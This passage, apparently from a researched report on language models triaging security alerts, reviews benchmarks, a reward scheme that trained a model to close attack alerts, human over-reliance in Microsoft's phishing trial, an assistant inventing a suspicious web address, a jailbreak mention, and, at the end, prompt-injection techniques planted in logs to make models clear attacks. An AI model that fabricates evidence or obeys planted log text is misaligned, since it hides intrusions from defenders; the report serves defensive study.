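| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full team and used less than a fifth as many tokens. It differs from the earlier agents mostly in its instructions. According to its prompt, a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, a search that finds nothing is not evidence that an alert is harmless, and the alert's text may be the only clue to a scan. The agents all had the same alerts, model and search tools, but apparently not this advice. A useful follow-up would be to give the one-pass agent the same instructions and count how many of its 91 misses remain.

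The advice also suits this attack very well, since scans produced nearly all the attack alerts. Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. They kept those alerts out of the test, but a test on another part of the same attack is still fairly easy.

AIDA did well on a second set of logs that it had not been tuned on. These logs contained a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated 2 of 317 harmless ones. But with only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 1% to 24%.

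The choice of model still matters a great deal. On the 300-alert sample, AIDA running on Qwen3.5 9B, a small model with downloadable weights, matched GPT-4.1, with 4 missed attack alerts and 1 false alarm. With Gemma 4 31B, it missed no attack alerts but escalated 31 harmless ones. It missed 21 of the 54 attack alerts with the larger GPT-OSS 120B, and 49 with Llama 3.1 8B, which dates from 2024.

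### A two-rule lookup beats every agent

The benchmark has a serious weakness, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the sample and none of the harmless ones. One rule, which fires when a web server returns an error in the 400 range, produced 187 attack alerts. The other, which fires on repeated errors of that kind from one source, produced 33.

So a few lines of code could escalate every alert from those two rules and close everything else. On this sample, the result would be:

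| | Attack alerts closed | Harmless alerts escalated | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the five agents (one-pass) | 91 | 1 | 0.744 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 | 0.958 |
| Two-rule lookup | 5 | 0 | 0.989 |

The comparison is unfair to the agents, because choosing those two rules requires the sample's labels, which nobody in a SOC would have in advance. On an ordinary web server, mistyped addresses and broken links cause errors in the 400 range all day, so a team that escalated every one would have too many to investigate. Closing a single web error as routine is a reasonable guess on most networks, though it is wrong on this one.

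The lookup helps check what the benchmark measures. A high score here mostly means that an agent escalated web errors caused by two scans. It is very little evidence that the agent can detect stolen passwords, malicious insiders or an intruder moving between machines. The five alerts that the lookup misses appear to come from the service scan and the theft of administrator rights, since the two web scans account for exactly 220. AIDA closed four of those five. Three of them were identical to harmless log lines except for the time and process number, so an agent could not have identified them as attacks from the alert text alone.

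The 225 alerts also come from one attack, so an analyst who received any of them might well have uncovered the rest. Even the self-questioning agent, which missed 70% of the alerts, escalated 67. Its miss rate alone therefore doesn't show that a SOC would have missed the intrusion.

The transcripts are probably more useful than the headline percentages, because an agent that treats an empty search result as a sign that nothing is wrong could do so in any SOC, whichever rule triggered the alert.

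### Counting whole attacks

Canale, a November 2026 study, avoids the problem of repeated alerts by counting an attack as lost only if no alert about it reaches an analyst. It bases its simulated company on what Google has published about its own infrastructure. The simulation has 35 log sources and 26 types of attack, including a compromised laptop, an insider abusing emergency access and theft of an AI model's weights.

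The simulator also generates harmless activity that resembles these attacks, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to an outage. For the triage test, Canale added a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday, so that some legitimate behaviour would also be new. The simulator labels every event, so researchers can follow an attack from the first log entry to the analyst's queue.

In a two-day run, the simulator staged 73 attacks that counted toward the score. The detectors raised alerts on 39 of them, and the language model then decided which alerts to close. Canale tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, and Gemini 4, one of the strongest models now available.

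| Triage | Detected attacks lost (of 39) | False positives per day |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 32.7 |
| Flash-Lite | 17 | 2.7 |
| Flash-Lite with limits on what it may close | 11 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 | 12 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4, with rare and severe signals going straight to analysts | 9 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9 | 9.3 |

When used as a plain filter, the models removed about 90% of the false positives but also discarded 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. A manager who saw only the shorter queue would think the filter had worked well, because the discarded attacks would no longer appear there.

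The models were given real evidence of attacks and judged it harmless. No answer cited an event that was missing from the material, so invented evidence did not cause the misses. Knowing who owned which device and service helped. When Canale withheld the tables with this information, the share of all attacks that Flash-Lite passed on to analysts fell from 30% to 21%.

The limits in the third row are a deterministic policy that lets the model close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9 and the detectors' risk score is below 0.9. This recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that Flash-Lite had missed and added 4.6 false positives a day. The trade-off is good for most SOCs, but it still left 11 detected attacks without an alert.

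### Limiting what the model may close

Canale's complete system limits the model further and gives it better alerts. The system sends rare and severe signals straight to analysts, along with any alert that has a risk score of 0.9 or more. Gemini 4 receives only the rest, under the same limits on closing. The detection rules are also better tuned, and the system passes part of the risk from one account or machine to others connected to it.

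Over three two-day simulations, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. Analysts received 102 of those regardless of the model's verdict, so only 25 depended on it, and the model missed none of them. False positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

The model still closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had set off at least one other alert that stayed open. The system works largely because detecting an attack doesn't depend on a single verdict. This is harder to achieve when an attack leaves only one trace, as the Bitcoin mining in Illinois did.

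On three new simulations, generated after the design was final, Gemini 4 missed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its triage. Across all six runs, it missed 4 of 48, or about 8%, which is fewer than 2% of the 255 attacks the detectors found. This is the best result so far for a current model with the power to close alerts, though it comes from the same simulator that was used to guide the design.

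The detectors missed far more attacks than the model did. In the first three simulations, the system found 113 of 128 attacks of the types its rules were tuned for, but only 14 of 81 of the types written later. The model missed none of the attacks that reached it, so the detectors account for all 67 misses among the later types. Better detectors also improved the model's results. In one run, Gemini 4 forwarded 37% of all attacks behind the simpler detectors and 67% behind the tuned ones, with the same number of false positives.

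These percentages may not carry over to a real company. The simulation has about 49 attacks a day for 200 people, and its logs are unusually complete. Canale's detection systems had only one kind of log when tested on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, and they found the staged intruders only once within a limit of 100 false positives a day. The figures above also don't account for an attacker who writes a cover story for the model, which Canale tested separately.

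### How a reward can teach a model to close attacks

Some organisations will want to train their own triage model because their logs must stay in-house. Canale trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, first with supervised training on alerts labelled with the correct verdict. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produced several answers to each alert, software scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

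To test the model on unfamiliar attacks, Canale left ten attack types out of the training data. After supervised training, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts from those types. Canale then ran reinforcement learning six times from that starting point, and every run raised the rate, to between 43% and 86%. The rate for familiar attacks also rose, from 11% to between 14% and 34%. By contrast, a second round of supervised training reduced wrongful closures to 13% for the unfamiliar types and 2% for the familiar ones.

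The scoring offers a likely explanation. Apart from points for citing the right evidence, which don't depend on the verdict, the model's reward was:

| Verdict | If the alert is an attack | If it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Close | −1 | +1 |
| Send to review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Call it an attack | +1 | −0.5 |

Suppose the chance that an alert is an attack is p. The average reward for each verdict is then:

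- Close: −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p
- Send to review: 0.5p
- Call it an attack: p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5

Closing an alert earns more than sending it for review when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, which means p < 0.4. Closing also earns more than calling the alert an attack throughout that range, so a model that maximises its reward should close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. Review is the best choice only between 40% and 50%. No SOC would choose those thresholds deliberately, but they follow from reward values that each look sensible on their own.

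A heavier penalty for closing an attack should fix this. If the penalty is L instead of 1, closing is the better choice only when p < 1/(L + 1.5). A penalty of 5 lowers the threshold to about 15%, and a threshold of 1% would require a penalty of 98.5.

Canale tried the fivefold penalty in two runs, and the model closed 43% and 70% of the unfamiliar attack alerts, compared with 57% and 68% before. One reason the penalty didn't consistently help is the training method, GRPO, which compares each answer's score with those of the other answers to the same alert, then divides the difference by how widely the scores vary. If the answers include only closures and reviews, a larger penalty increases both the difference and the variation by the same factor, so the change cancels out.

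The explanation remains a hypothesis. Testing it would require the model's own estimate of p, but the trained model stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer. Most alerts also provided nothing to learn from in training, because the answers sampled for each alert usually earned the same score.

Reinforcement learning sometimes helped. When training covered every attack type, it reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. In the complete system, the model with one round of supervised training missed 15 of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it, and adding reinforcement learning cut that to 4. The version with two supervised rounds missed none. A buyer should therefore ask how a vendor's model does on attack types it never trained on, and whether the vendor repeated the training enough times to measure this reliably.

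### What changes when the model gets different evidence

Four other tests help to explain why miss rates vary so much.

*SecAlertBench* contains 8,322 real alerts from the SOCs of three large companies, covering 241 alert types. Of these alerts, 2,496 are attacks. The model gets the contents of each alert, including the web request and response, but can't search for anything else. On average, the sixteen models tested missed 20.3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 44.1% of the harmless alerts.

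The published average F1 of 0.71 is also higher than the models would score on a real queue. That score is consistent with a test that had equal numbers of attacks and harmless alerts, which is how the example command in the published code samples them. With the dataset's own mix, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 0.56. The published averages cover all sixteen models, so the best models may do much better.

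The triage test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* gives far more encouraging results. It has 135 alerts, 55 from attacks and 80 harmless:

| Model | Attacks missed (of 55) | Harmless alerts called attacks (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 34 |

Here each alert came with a recording of the network traffic around it, cut to about 10,000 packets. The model could analyse the recording with the usual tools but didn't have to work out which of a company's logs to search, the step where the ALERT-BENCH agents most often went wrong. The recordings also come from two public research datasets, which may have been in the models' training data. GPT-5 refused some of the tasks without a jailbreak prompt, a text meant to override its safety training, and few companies would want to rely on one in their SOC.

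Eilertsen and colleagues at the University of Oslo tested how much a structured search adds. They invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and attached it to half an hour of logs from a web server. In one version the server was under attack, and in the other it wasn't. The model could choose from a menu of prepared database queries, write one of its own and search the text logs for keywords. It then called the alert malicious, benign or uncertain. Each of four models ran 100 times on each version:

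| Model | Attack: called malicious | Attack: called benign | No attack: called benign | No attack: called uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 | 3 | 85 | 14 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 | 0 | 89 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 | 4 | 52 | 48 |

Without the searches, the models saw only the alert and a short statistical overview, and none ever called the attack malicious. The Oslo paper describes those answers as wrongly benign, but by its own figures most were "uncertain", which is a sensible response to an alert with no content. Claude 3 Haiku answered "uncertain" 99 times and GPT-5-mini 100 times.

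The improvement is good evidence that retrieving the right records matters, which fits the ALERT-BENCH transcripts, but poor evidence for a low miss rate. Running a model 100 times on one attack measures its consistency on that attack, not how often it would miss others. GPT-5-mini got a perfect score, but it also called every harmless run uncertain, so an analyst would have had to look at all of them.

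### Comparison with older machine learning

In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (2026), Rieger, Shah and colleagues at the University of Gloucestershire compared language models with much simpler software. They generated 178 alerts in a small lab network, 104 from staged attacks and 74 from harmless activity. Eight language models classified each alert from its text alone, with a two-sentence prompt and no tools.

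GPT-4.1 missed 31 of the 104 attacks and wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 harmless alerts. GPT-4o mini missed 5 attacks but flagged 54 harmless alerts. GPT-4.5 Preview had the best balance among OpenAI's models, missing 7 attacks and flagging 25 harmless alerts. It cost 12 cents per alert, and OpenAI has since withdrawn it.

A linear support vector machine, a method from the 1990s, achieved a higher F1 than any of the eight models. It turns an alert into a list of word counts, giving rare words more weight, and learns which words tend to separate attacks from harmless activity. It runs on an ordinary computer at almost no cost.

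It was trained on labelled alerts from the same lab, a large advantage over the language models, which were given no examples. Rieger and colleagues repeatedly trained it on four fifths of the alerts and tested it on the rest. Many of the attacks came from one testing toolkit, so the test alerts probably shared much of their wording with the training alerts. This is a milder form of the ALERT-BENCH lookup, since the software could rely on the answers to similar alerts instead of reasoning about new ones.

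A SOC can also train on past answers, because its analysts have closed and escalated thousands of alerts. For recurring alert types, a simple classifier trained on those decisions is a strong alternative to a language model, and anyone selling a language model for the job should have to show that it performs better. The classifier is likely to struggle with attacks that look nothing like earlier ones. In *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations*, the most accurate conventional classifiers missed most of the critical threats, though the language models that caught them also raised a very large number of false alarms. Hand-tuned rules also struggle with unfamiliar attacks. In Canale's simulation, they caught 85% of the attacks they were tuned for and 22% of those written later.

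The most important question in this comparison is whether language models cope better with unfamiliar attacks, and there is little evidence on it. Canale's small trained model did worse on them. None of these studies reports a separate miss rate on unfamiliar attacks for a large current model that also has many ordinary alerts to sort.

### Most of the models are out of date

Gemini 4 is the only model named in these tests that ranks among the strongest in December 2026.

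| Test | Models | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues | GPT-4.1 for the main results; Llama 3.1, GPT-OSS 120B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B for AIDA only | GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS are outdated; the other two are newer but small |
| Canale | Gemini 4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-4B | Gemini 4 is current; Flash-Lite is a recent budget model; Qwen3-4B is outdated |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-Reasoner, GPT-4o mini | All outdated |
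| Eilertsen and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3 30B, Gemma 3 27B | All outdated |
| Rieger and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions, GPT-4.5 Preview, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo 3 | All outdated |

Newer models would probably miss fewer attacks. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, already a year old, did much better than GPT-4o mini on the same alerts, so the 40% to 70% from ALERT-BENCH shouldn't be read as the miss rate of a product on sale today. But a strong model isn't enough, since Gemini 4 still missed 12 of 39 attacks when Canale let it close alerts freely. The limits on closing alerts and the quality of the detectors made a large difference to how many attacks the same model missed.

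### The measurement that would settle it

SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a post from a security vendor's lab, argues that the field still doesn't measure what matters to defenders, despite the growing number of benchmarks. For triage, the missing measurement is the share of real attacks that a current model would filter out before analysts in a working SOC saw them.

A SOC could measure how many attacks a model misses by running it in the background for several months and recording which alerts it would close, while analysts carried on as before. Checking a random sample of those alerts would not work, because attacks are too rare. Suppose the model would wrongly close 20 attack alerts among 950,000 closures. A sample of 3,000 would contain, on average, 0.06 of the attack alerts. The reviewers would almost certainly find nothing and might conclude that the model was safe.

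The SOC would therefore have to stage its own attacks without telling the analysts or the people who tune the model. Many of the attacks should be of types that neither the detection rules nor the model's instructions were written for. An attack should count as missed only if the model closed every alert about it. Attacks that set off no alert should be counted separately, because no triage tool could have caught them. If 59 independent attacks set off alerts and the model missed none, the team could be 95% confident that the miss rate for attacks of that kind was below 5%, since 0.95^59 ≈ 0.05. With one miss, it would need 93 attacks to show the same thing.

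The same alerts should also go to a simple classifier trained on the SOC's past decisions, and to analysts working at their normal pace. The analysts' result matters because, without a model, alerts often go unread. Where they do, a model that misses one attack in ten could still be an improvement. None of the studies above ran this comparison in a working SOC.

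## Whether human reviewers catch the model's mistakes

Official guidance calls for human approval of risky actions, but approval prevents a mistake only if the reviewer notices it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), twelve analysts reviewed six cases from their own SOC without AI. They correctly judged whether there was a real problem 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. An analyst who doesn't know why an alert fired will struggle to notice that a model's explanation is wrong.

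### Microsoft's phishing trial

Microsoft has run the most useful experiment on how a model's verdict affects a reviewer, but its earlier research was mostly about productivity. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) found that an AI assistant made people faster and more accurate at four tasks, including summarising incidents. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) examined live operations in more than 150 organisations, but without random assignment it couldn't establish that the AI caused the gains.

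The newer trial tested Microsoft's phishing triage agent and included deliberate errors. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) got emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The blind group (59) got the emails that the agent considered malicious first, but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.
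- The aware group (56) got the same order as the blind group and also saw the agent's verdicts and reasons.

Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono created some. To plant a miss, he changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached its reasons for clearing a similar but genuine email. For example, he gave a fake Microsoft 365 message the reasons the agent had written for a real one.

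Every analyst's 25 emails included one planted miss and one planted false alarm, so the agent was right about four of the five emails it called malicious and 19 of the 20 it called harmless. Bono told the aware group to expect roughly this accuracy.

The table gives the share of analysts whose judgement matched the agent's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts would have reached the same answer anyway.

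| Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrongly (planted false alarm) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrongly (planted miss) | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict also cleared the email, compared with 17% of the control group.

The agent's verdicts of "malicious" had much less influence. The aware group accepted slightly more false alarms than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The aware group also spent 53% more time than the control group on each malicious email. Bono concludes that these analysts were not approving these verdicts without checking them.

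That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't mean the analysts were good at rejecting false alarms, since more than half accepted the one they saw. With one false alarm per analyst, the six-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect.

As a rough guide, these rates suggest that human approval might prevent many wrongful containment actions, but far from all of them. If each malicious verdict had been a proposal to disable an account, the aware group would have stopped 46% of the wrongful actions, along with 12% of the justified ones.

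### Should people review harmless verdicts?

Microsoft's agent closes reported emails that it considers harmless, and analysts review only the rest. Microsoft says that more than 90% of reported emails are false positives in most organisations, so this removes most of the queue.

The aware group reviewed all 25 emails, so Bono could calculate how they would have done if they had seen only the ones the agent flagged. On the original collection, where 12% of emails were malicious and the agent made no mistakes, they would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. With the planted errors and 20% of emails malicious, they would have found 3.1 times as many per minute.

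In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from removing harmless emails from the queue, and the rest from the verdicts and explanations. An analyst who reads 12 emails instead of 100 will find the malicious ones faster if the filter is right.

Microsoft has advertised the result as "6.5X more malicious alerts", leaving out "per analyst minute". The shorter claim can't be true of this trial, because the control group found 79% of the malicious emails without the agent.

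Bono argues that people need not review the agent's verdicts of "harmless". Reviewing them takes a lot of time, and he expects little benefit because analysts tend to agree with the agent even when it is wrong.

The same result can also be read as a warning about human review. An organisation that asks analysts to check the agent's harmless verdicts may think it has a strong safeguard, but nearly half of the attacks the agent misses would get past the analyst too. Ending the review would make this worse, because the organisation would then also miss the attacks that analysts catch.

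Suppose that staff report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and that the agent has the accuracy Bono simulated. It clears 880 emails, 24 of them wrongly. Applying the trial's rates to those 880 gives:

| Review of the cleared emails | Malicious emails recovered (of 24) | Harmless emails called malicious (of 856) | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts see the agent's verdict | 13 | 120 | 26 hours |
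| Analysts don't see the verdict | 20 | 300 | 35 hours |

(Bono labels the times per email as seconds, but they only add up as minutes.)

Reviewing the cleared emails would raise the share of malicious emails caught from about 70% to 81%. That is a larger benefit than Bono suggests, but reviewers would spend two hours and raise about nine false alarms for each extra malicious email they found. His conclusion is defensible for reported phishing because at least one recipient was suspicious enough to report the email, although colleagues may have received it too.

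Bono's claim that closing emails without review does not reduce protection is harder to accept. With the planted errors, the control group caught 79% of malicious emails, compared with 70% for the agent and analysts together. The gap shrank to four points after Bono adjusted for experience, and it was not statistically significant. The trial therefore found no clear loss of protection, but it did not rule one out.

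The case for skipping review is also weaker outside phishing. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent*, the successor product, can also resolve identity and cloud alerts, which the trial didn't test. A wrong verdict on one of those alerts could leave an intruder in control of an account, and finding that intruder would be well worth two hours of work.

### How far to trust the trial

The collection contained only 11 malicious emails, and Bono used ten of them for the planted misses. Recruiting more analysts would not have made the emails more varied, so a few unusually convincing ones could have affected the result.

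The errors were also artificial, since the agent had originally classified these emails correctly. The emails it misses in practice are probably harder, and people may miss more of those too, with or without its verdict. But when the agent makes a real mistake, its reasons may contain a clue that something is wrong. Bono had made sure that the false reasons didn't obviously contradict the email.

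The order of the emails may explain part of the effect. The aware group always saw the planted miss after the five flagged emails, among others the agent had cleared, while the control group could see it anywhere in the queue. The blind group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but without the verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts. Bono reports only the aware and control groups in this comparison.

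The analysts also had good reason to trust the agent when it called an email harmless. On the 20 emails the agent cleared, analysts in the aware group correctly identified about four more harmless emails on average than those in the control group, but missed 0.3 more malicious ones. Trusting the agent was therefore the better choice unless a missed attack was more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. The trial gave analysts four points for identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless one, and they earned more for accuracy and speed. A SOC that considers a missed attack a hundred times worse than a false alarm would want its analysts to be more suspicious.

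Finally, Bono works for Microsoft, which has an interest in finding that human review adds little because its product closes emails without it. That is a good reason for someone outside the company to repeat the trial, especially since the design is simple to copy.

### Analysts in a university SOC

The researchers who took entry-level posts in a university SOC worked there for 14 months and built an AI assistant for its analysts. Their paper, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), describes how six other analysts used the assistant on 108 real tickets between April and July 2026. The assistant ran mostly on GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small model with downloadable weights. It gathered evidence and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation, but an analyst had to close the ticket.

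The analysts kept at least some of the draft's text on 91% of tickets, its recommendation on 69% and its verdict on 67%. They were clearly willing to disagree with it, but almost always in the same direction. The published totals imply these outcomes:

| Assistant's verdict | Analyst: harmless | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
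| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts made the verdict less serious on 34 tickets and more serious on two. They accepted all 38 harmless verdicts.

This resembles the pattern in Microsoft's trial, but nobody independently checked the tickets, so all 38 verdicts may have been right. Analysts also had a good reason, specific to the campus, for many of the downgrades. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain tickets they closed as harmless involved a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. Attackers use these tunnels, but students running their own devices on campus use them too.

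The analysts caught some real mistakes. One alert linked to a known malware sample as background, and the assistant reported the malware as if it were on the machine. On another ticket, the assistant invented a suspicious web address, which an analyst discovered by asking where it had come from. In the earlier paper by Banstola and colleagues, the assistant classified a harmless request for an image named "Reverse(1)" as an attack and recommended isolating the machine, until one of the researchers told it to check the traffic itself. All three errors made harmless activity look more dangerous. The studies give no example of an analyst catching an attack that the assistant had called harmless.

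The researchers think their results ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. The evidence supports this for verdicts that call for further work, but there is little evidence for verdicts that the activity was harmless. The SOC's managers also gave only experienced analysts access to the tool, to reduce the risk of missed errors. Those analysts chose which tickets to use it on and knew it was experimental. Even so, they sent it a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. By the end, one of the heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

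The assistant's work became much easier to check when the researchers had ordinary software attach a screenshot of each lookup result. The model could only produce text, so it couldn't fake the screenshots. Analysts had used the assistant on only three tickets in four weeks when it described its lookups in text, and they used it on 105 more after the change.

Requiring a screenshot of each lookup helps catch a model that reports a VirusTotal result without looking anything up. It doesn't help if the model looks in the wrong place. A search of the wrong hour produces a genuine screenshot of an empty result, which an analyst may find more convincing than a written statement that nothing was found. Empty searches accounted for many of the missed attacks in ALERT-BENCH, so a reviewer needs to check the search terms and time range as well as the result.

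### What makes people rely on a model too much

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations and asked them to rate five risks of language models. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. A few interviewees admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One SOC manager expected people to skip one review because the tool had worked well so far, and then to skip more.

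Most of the interviewees wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. Microsoft's trial gives this some support, since the agent made analysts' judgement worse when it wrongly called something harmless, but didn't clearly do so when it called something malicious. But more false alarms mean more work, and the interviewees listed time pressure and fatigue among the causes of over-reliance.

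The effort of correcting a mistake probably matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. In a SOC, an analyst who accepts the model's verdict that an alert is harmless can close it, but rejecting the verdict means starting an investigation.

The effect of explanations is less predictable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research and notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) compared four kinds of explanation for simulated alerts. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students.

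| Explanation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% |
| Two or three sentences of prose | 71% |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% |
| Confidence score, with further explanation on request | 82% |

Novices tended to trust the prose too readily, which matters because language models normally produce prose. However, Rajhans doesn't separate the cases in which the AI was wrong, so the results don't show which explanation best helps people catch its errors. Rajhans works for a security vendor, Palo Alto Networks.

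A tool's early performance may influence how people use it later. In a simulated SOC run by Malamas and Koutras (2026) for *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, some participants began accepting the AI's advice almost automatically after a run of correct answers. Others saw an error early and stayed sceptical even when the tool improved. The explanation is plausible, but the paper also states that every participant saw the same alerts in the same order. If so, early errors can't easily explain the differences between participants.

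People also differ in how readily they follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which did not study security alerts, found that cadets at the US Military Academy had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on easy tasks, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and other factors. The difference might be due to training or to the kind of person who becomes a cadet.

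### Better ways to review

Having reviewers decide before they see the model's verdict reduces over-reliance, according to earlier evidence cited in *Trusting the Tool*, but doesn't eliminate it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists first judged tissue samples on their own and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

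Those 38 errors are about 7% of all assessments. That figure isn't comparable to the 46% in Microsoft's trial, because the 46% covers only cases in which the AI was wrong.

Reviewers who decide first also have to do most of the investigation by hand, so a SOC could have time for this only on a sample of alerts or on the most serious ones. Showing reviewers the model's searches and their results, but not its verdict, would take less work. None of these studies tested that on security alerts.

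A second model could do the review instead, as in AIDA. Tsegai and colleagues gave AIDA's reviewer a separate context, because a model that reviews a verdict in the context where it was produced can introduce new errors. Better confidence scores might help human reviewers. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested them in a simulation that used fixed rules in place of analysts. They designed an experiment with people but haven't run it.

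Thurner and colleagues propose comparing junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with and without a model, while varying the explanations they see. To settle whether people should review alerts the model judges harmless, the experiment would also need real mistakes by a current model, perhaps on attacks staged in a working SOC. Researchers could randomly assign each wrongly cleared alert to a reviewer who sees the model's verdict, one who sees only the evidence, or one who must decide before seeing the verdict. They would count the attacks recovered, the harmless alerts escalated and the hours spent. The test should run for months, because a session with 25 emails can't show what happens once reviewing becomes a habit.

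A test would need only about 40 wrongly cleared attacks per design to reliably detect a difference as large as the one in Microsoft's trial, between catching 54% and 83% of the misses. It would need about 380 per design to detect an improvement from 54% to 64%. Few SOCs could stage that many attacks without making their analysts unusually alert, so several would probably have to pool their results.

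The experiment should also include proposed containment actions. The university analysts often deleted the assistant's recommendations, but nobody checked whether they were right to. None of these studies measured how often analysts would notice that they were being asked to approve isolating the wrong machine.

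## Whether attackers can steer the model through the logs

Analysts and models rely on logs to judge an alert, and attackers write part of what the logs contain. A web server logs the address each visitor requests and the browser name sent with the request. The record of a failed login can include whatever username somebody typed. Command lines, email headers and domain lookups also carry text that an outsider may have chosen. In the invented FIN-22 case, the intruder could give the scheduled task any name and chose "UpdateCheck", which sounds routine.

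A language model reads log text in the same stream as its own instructions. This allows *prompt injection*, in which an outsider places text in a model's input to change what the model does. An attacker targeting a model that browses the web has to plant text on a page and hope the model visits it. In a SOC, the logging system delivers the text, because it exists to record hostile activity. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that one request can carry both an attack and the text meant to hide it.

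Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* lists other outcomes an attacker may want besides a closed alert: decoy investigations, agents that can't reach any conclusion, and agents that use their own tools on the attacker's behalf. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models against attacks with four aims: hiding activity, raising false alarms, extracting information and taking over the output. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average.

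### Four kinds of planted text

Success depends heavily on what the text says and what the model has to produce. Pandey and Bhujang compared four kinds:

- **Direct commands** tell the model to ignore its instructions.
- **False authority** claims that somebody on the security team has already cleared the activity.
- **Imitated structure** makes the log entry appear to end early and adds a fake conclusion after it.
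- **Disguised commands** imitate encoded text to get past keyword filters.

They generated 200 log entries for each test, 120 of them malicious, and added planted text to one field of each malicious entry. GPT-4o mini then classified the entries, summarised them or recommended a response. Four kinds of text, three tasks and four levels of defence made 48 combinations. With no defence, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

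| Planted text | Attack classified as harmless | Summary corrupted | Unsafe recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct commands | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitated structure | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Disguised commands | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Direct commands used to work much better. A simulated analyst that the researchers built from earlier published results predicted that direct commands would hide 92% of the attacks. The real model followed none of them when classifying, probably because developers have trained models to resist that familiar wording.

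Summaries were the easiest output to corrupt. A model writing a summary has to decide what to mention, so planted text can succeed just by getting the attack left out. By the researchers' count, none of the summaries corrupted by imitated structure carried an explicit label of "benign", so software that looks for that label would have caught none of them. (The one example they print does contain the word, so the count may be slightly off.)

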